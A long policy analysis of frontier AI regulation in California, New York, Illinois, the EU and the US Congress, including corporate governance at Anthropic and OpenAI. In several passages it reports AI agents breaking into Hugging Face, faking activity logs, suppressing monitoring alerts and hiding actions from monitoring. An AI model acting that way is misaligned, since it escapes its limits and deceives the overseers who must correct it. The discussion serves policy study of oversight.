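The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

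The laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few companies could therefore afford to leave them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties in 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
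| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Companies say whether they used any | No audit requirement | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

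The Illinois deadline comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), which describes the version of the bill that legislators passed. The fines and the audit date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that any general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. European officials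 therefore receive more information than California's do, though the public is guaranteed less than in California. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

Both thresholds miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times as much training compute to count as a frontier model in California. A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be near the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. California's Department of Technology must recommend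 updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027.

The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. Ball gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends heavily on research but plans no product until it reaches superintelligence. With little revenue, such a company would not have to publish a safety framework in California, however powerful its model, though it would still have to report serious incidents if it passed the compute threshold. Ball would base the duty to publish on research spending instead.

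California's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The definition covers attacks and loss of control, but not falling wages or the lasting concentration of power in a few hands, and it expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also fault it for omitting disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

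### One model under California's law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts a training run in January that will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 applies as soon as the training begins. The company must already have a safety framework on its website, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, how it protects the weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It might promise, for example, to restrict answers about biology if the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company doesn't need the state's approval for the framework.

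In April the company starts using the finished model for its own research. It doesn't have to publish a report yet, because it hasn't released the model. But it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The company releases the model on 1 September. By then it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can publish the report on the day of release, so customers can start using the model before anyone outside the company has read it.

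On 10 October, engineers discover that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring since August. If this counts as a critical safety incident, the company must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 25 October. If the incident also puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly can lawfully report much later than one that monitors them well.

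The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law and will see only anonymised, combined information in a yearly summary. If the company responds by rewriting its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain any material change.

An engineer who thinks managers ignored the problem may have legal protection for reporting it, depending on the engineer's job. SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works only on making the model faster would have to rely on the state's older, more general protections. Winshell (2025) reports in *California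 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

The protection is fairly strong for those it does cover. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois adds internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Tam's *United States* describes a narrower Connecticut law that deals mainly with internal reporting and whistleblowers.

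### The first year

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks are little evidence that the law has worked. The law now bars large developers from abandoning their frameworks without explanation. That could matter, since KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warned that many of them were quietly weakening their commitments.

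SB 53's incident-reporting duty failed its most prominent test. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

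The attack arguably belonged in that last group. METR found that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But SB 53 doesn't define how much extra risk is "material", so a company must judge this before deciding whether to report. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

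Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a secure portal for the reports, but the first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

An investigation has produced information that was not in the public record. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. But the company's answers seem to have been limited. The state's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes them as mostly public information, blog posts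 and redacted messages.

Voluntary openness had limits too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had begun leaving messages in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did in that period, but it couldn't show what managers knew beforehand.

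California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. Both claims rely on broader laws than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

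California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. The state is also asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices and for the profits from those practices. These requests could matter far more than the penalty.

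University researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the fall may not mean that every developer became more secretive. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so these scores can serve as a baseline for judging the law.

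California may soon tighten its rules. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. In November, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended that companies report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers, and requiring companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also proposed compulsory testing and shutdown powers, which go well beyond disclosure.

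A lower reporting threshold would catch cases like the Hugging Face attack, but officials would have to handle many more reports. If ten companies each reported 80 incidents a year, the office would receive about three every working day. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Do published promises bind anyone?

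Critics worry that a company can write one safety document to comply with the law and a separate one for its own use. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' requirements. It already had a Preparedness Framework for deciding how to handle dangerous models. In principle, a company could make modest promises in the legal document and keep its ambitious ones in a voluntary document that it can drop at any time.

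Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. To prove a breach, the attorney general would usually need evidence from inside the company, which is why the narrow protection for whistleblowers matters. Keeping internal goals separate from the published framework also has an advantage, because if every internal goal could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason to set easier ones.

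An earlier draft of California's bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law still leaves the standards largely to companies. A company can comply by promising and running a single weak test, but it breaks the law if it promises ten strong tests and runs nine. Companies' lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague promises.

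Defenders of SB 53 reply that publication exposes weak promises, lets customers and journalists compare frameworks, and lets legislators turn the best practices into requirements. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as a way to build the evidence for future rules without halting the technology's development. This is plausible, but it depends on companies disclosing enough for readers to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) compared SB 53 with ten governance principles and found that the law met them only partly or vaguely.

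Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will only check whether companies meet their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An audit could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but not one whose standards were too weak. Auditors may also be lenient. CalMatters quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but later negotiations removed it.

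The American fines are too small to change this by themselves. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. If skipping tests earned a company $2 billion, as in the example used for premise 4, California's fine would not deter it. Disclosure is more likely to influence companies through lawsuits, lost customers and the threat of stricter laws.

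Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should be followed by further measures. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The law's first year supports their case for better incident reporting in particular, since the law didn't require a report of the best-known loss of control so far.

### What disclosure costs

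SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law doesn't require anyone to check routinely that the redactions are justified. As METR's study of Anthropic showed, the redacted material may be what readers most need to judge a company's conclusions. Publishing it, though, could speed up a race between developers if it revealed how to make models more capable.

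Detailed safety reports can help attackers too. A report that identified which kinds of harmful request a monitor missed would help engineers elsewhere fix the same fault, but it would also show criminals what to try. Sending such details only to officials reduces that danger, but the officials must be able to understand them and share them with others who need them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. New York is well placed to try this because the office that will administer its AI law is part of its financial regulator. However, each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

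Compliance is a heavier burden for smaller companies because much of the cost is fixed. If reports, lawyers and record-keeping cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. California therefore requires little of frontier developers below its revenue threshold: mainly basic facts about each released model, reports of critical incidents and honest statements about catastrophic risk. As a result, the public learns less about the risks these developers pose. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

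Three similar state laws cost less to follow than three unrelated ones, and a company that can report within 72 hours can also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. California may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. There is a separate dispute over whether Congress should replace the state laws altogether.

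Companies may also become less candid if their reports can be used against them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. They include an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to investigate less or describe the results more vaguely.

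Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that report near misses quickly and in full. It would need similar exceptions, or a company could run a reckless test, report the damage and escape responsibility. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them in court.

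## Proposals to test, slow or stop development

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois give officials no power to block a dangerous model. Anthropic supported those laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants governments to have that power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that disclosure was the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that Claude Mythos Preview proved serious risks had arrived.

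By September 2026, Amodei had two more reasons for pacing AI development. AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he estimates that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This estimate is one executive's guess, but the break-in is well documented.

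The table lists the main American proposals, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Type | Main proposals | What they would add to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anthropic's framework, FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, and a government power to block models or suspend work |
| Shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to keep a working way of stopping a system |
| Pacing | Amodei's essays | A wait before a new model helps to build the next one |
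| Prohibition | Sanders-Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

### Testing by outsiders

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover rich laboratories with no products, which California's law largely does not cover. Developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers.

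Each developer would also have to bring in an independent evaluator to see its unredacted risk report, test its best models and publish a review. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Anthropic offers several options for blocking models. Under one, an agency could act if a company hadn't completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, stop it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

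The framework's definition of a reportable incident is close to California's, including the exception for some deception during tests. A company could therefore decide, as OpenAI apparently did, that it didn't have to report a break-in like the one in July.

OpenAI published its own policy report on 3 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company's view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. This supports binding rules in principle but does not specify what a government should do when a model fails a test.

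The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers would have heavier duties, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license organisations to assess the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

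Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, wants licensed verifiers to compete and develop better methods, and the government to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. But if developers choose their own verifiers, verifiers could also compete by being lenient, and the government might not find out until after an accident. Fathom also wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems essential, since a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone had time to suspend it.

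### The comparison with aviation

Amodei models these rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Like AI, aircraft are useful, can kill many people if their makers are careless, and are too complicated for customers to check. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why evaluators need to be independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the plane, which then crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

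The comparison with aviation is weaker for measuring risk. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure to about one in a billion per flight hour, and they can estimate it from tests of parts and decades of flight records. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI model, which may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

AI models can also do harm before release, whereas an airliner is fairly harmless until it flies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late. Amodei's latest proposal partly deals with this by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also accepts that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules.

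### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of advanced AI keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that companies would also have to tell the government about incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

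An off switch works only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI was slow to stop its agents in July. The switch also can't shut down stolen or published copies of a model. The bill would be a fairly cheap precaution against some accidents, but it would do little about gradual loss of control, because people might come to depend too heavily on AI to turn it off.

### How a waiting period would work

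In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's September essay proposes pacing development in three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits for companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

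He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a better one. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

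Suppose a company needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. With no wait between models, the first four take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, or 15 months in total.

Suppose that each model has to wait three months before it can help, and that the company meanwhile uses the best older model it is allowed to use. After finishing the first model, the company works at the old speed for three months and completes three eighths of the second. It then uses the first model to finish the rest in 2.5 months, so the second model takes 5.5 months instead of 4. The third takes 3.5 months and the fourth takes 2, so all four take 19 months instead of 15.

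The company finishes the fourth model before the third model's waiting period ends. Once the older models are fast enough, the rule no longer guarantees people three months to study each model before its successor exists. A stricter law could make companies wait before they start training the successor.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. A summary quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government.

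Matching human abilities is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and leading companies may be close to matching them. The ability to overthrow a government is a much higher bar, but nobody could safely test for it. Regulators would probably have to ban systems above some earlier warning level, such as a given ability to do AI research, which would inevitably stop some harmless systems too.

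The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the group Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier AI development. Its director says this would give Congress time to write good laws.

### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

Axios reported that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture over open weights, made the same accusation about the November plan. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to go public.

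Anthropic clearly has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show the rules would be bad. Its framework exempts small developers and bars evaluators with a financial stake in the company they examine. These provisions would address much of the complaint about auditors if the government decided which evaluators were independent enough.

It's harder to say who would gain from a waiting period. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar law would hold back whichever company was ahead and let the others catch up, so it would help Anthropic only when Anthropic was behind.

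### China

President Trump sees AI as a contest with China that only one side can win. American rules wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, so the United States could lose its lead by slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Raschka's comparison in December put the best Chinese open model 93 days behind the frontier. A 90-day wait could therefore use up between a quarter and nearly all of the lead, and companies would have to wait again after each major advance. The loss would probably be smaller, because research would continue during the wait and Chinese developers partly learn from American models.

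According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add such controls to the annual defence bill. One of the three bills Amodei supports would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

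Chip controls could preserve the American lead during a delay in development, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a slowdown across several countries as an extremely complex form of arms control. The White House has at least taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

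### Who controls the power to block?

A government that can block dangerous models could also use that power against companies it dislikes. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

Anthropic's June framework suggests some protections. The agency might have to ask a court to block a model, and might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly.

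These protections could also give a reckless company more time. Anthropic used the court approach in a draft bill that it shared with some congressional offices, and critics objected. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's reply that the Commerce Department would need an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. For emergencies, the framework suggests temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. This seems a sensible compromise, since orders could take effect at once and an unjustified one would do limited damage.

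### What delay would cost

Slower progress could also delay advances that save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose faster AI progress would prevent five million deaths a year. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 1,600. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, so people will disagree about a delay if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

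The proposed wait should delay AI's benefits much less than a full pause would, because it would stop a model only from helping to build its successor. Doctors and scientists could use the model during the wait if it had passed its safety tests. Amodei also says that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to speed this up. For many patients, faster approval would matter more than a few months' delay in AI development.

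### Is pacing too weak?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He mainly criticises Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. If AI reached a critical level of capability after six more generations, as he supposes, these waits would add at most 84 days in total. Waits of 90 days could add up to about 18 months.

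Recent experience suggests that 14 days is too short. METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI took almost ten weeks to begin stopping the tests that led to the July break-in. Even 60 days would have been too short for either. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety researchers need enough time at every stage of development, even if AI does most of their work.

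Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment. He opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states could take the lead and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be safe, or how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong.

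A pause of fixed length may end before researchers have solved the problem. Amodei's safety thresholds could do more, because a company couldn't proceed until it met them. But Congress would need standards that companies couldn't easily game, and Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed risk reports and tests would be strict enough.

### State laws and liability

Preemption means that a federal law bars states from making their own rules on a matter. A federal law can set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in place. Anthropic suggests that Congress give companies 15 days to report an incident. This would cancel the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois if the law set a ceiling, but not if it set a floor.

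The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

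The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing that ban. The July bill was narrower, but still barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

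In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's argument is weaker for frontier safety than for consumer rules, because the existing state safety laws are similar and put most of their duties on a few large companies. A federal floor that states could exceed could still cause disputes. If a state required faster reports but covered fewer kinds of incident, a court would have to decide whether its law was stricter than the federal one.

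Amodei wants regulation to set minimum standards in most areas, and companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent dangers that regulators haven't thought of. It can't replace regulation, though, because nobody could sue after human extinction.

### What the new Congress can do

None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Members of Congress still disagree about preemption and which proposals a final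 law should include.

Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and prefers voluntary measures. *Free to Build* (2026) describes a June executive order that asks companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed an accord that commits their companies to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, but it has no legal force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, which supporters of regulation can use to argue for legislation.

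From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Some Republicans already sponsor AI safety bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats could also attach safety rules to a bill Trump wants, such as a defence bill. Even without a new law, their committees will be able to subpoena companies for records of undisclosed incidents.

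## Checks on companies and governments in practice

Congress hasn't given any agency a general power to block dangerous models, so frontier developers designed most of the restraints they operate under. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to protect the company's mission, even at the expense of profit, and both have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic has also tried to limit how the US military uses its model, and that dispute went to court. These cases show who can overrule whom when authority is divided, at least where someone has tried.

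### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the buyers got very little control. The table shows the five classes of share described in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

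| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few listed matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the directors | No |

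The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they wanted to stop a release that Amodei supported, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would. The board could then cancel the release or dismiss Amodei. This could work only if the trustees heard about the danger in time.

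The founders have to act as a group, which limits Amodei's personal power. A majority of them decides how to cast their votes, and if they can't agree, those votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' votes.

Before the offering, however, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders include the chief executive and the president, the people the trust most needs to restrain. Employees might refuse to support the founders, but many own ordinary shares and would lose money if a safety decision hurt the company.

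The trust will have more influence once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer therefore couldn't replace the whole board in one year.

So far the trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or blocking a decision. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. Five weeks later another director, Jay Kreps, resigned. Kingston, a business ethics professor, worked out in a forum comment that this left the board split three to three.

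The trustees' expertise may also limit what they notice. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five, but Kingston could find only three remaining trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah from global health, Richard Fontaine from national security and Ben Bernanke from economics. They may be good at spotting a conflict of interest, but would probably need specialist help to recognise a flawed test for deception.

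### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's history is the best evidence of what can happen when such a body acts. Until 2025, the directors of a nonprofit controlled the business. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part because of safety concerns. The board had the legal power to do this, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, and it was forced to reinstate him when nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The directors most concerned about safety then lost their seats.

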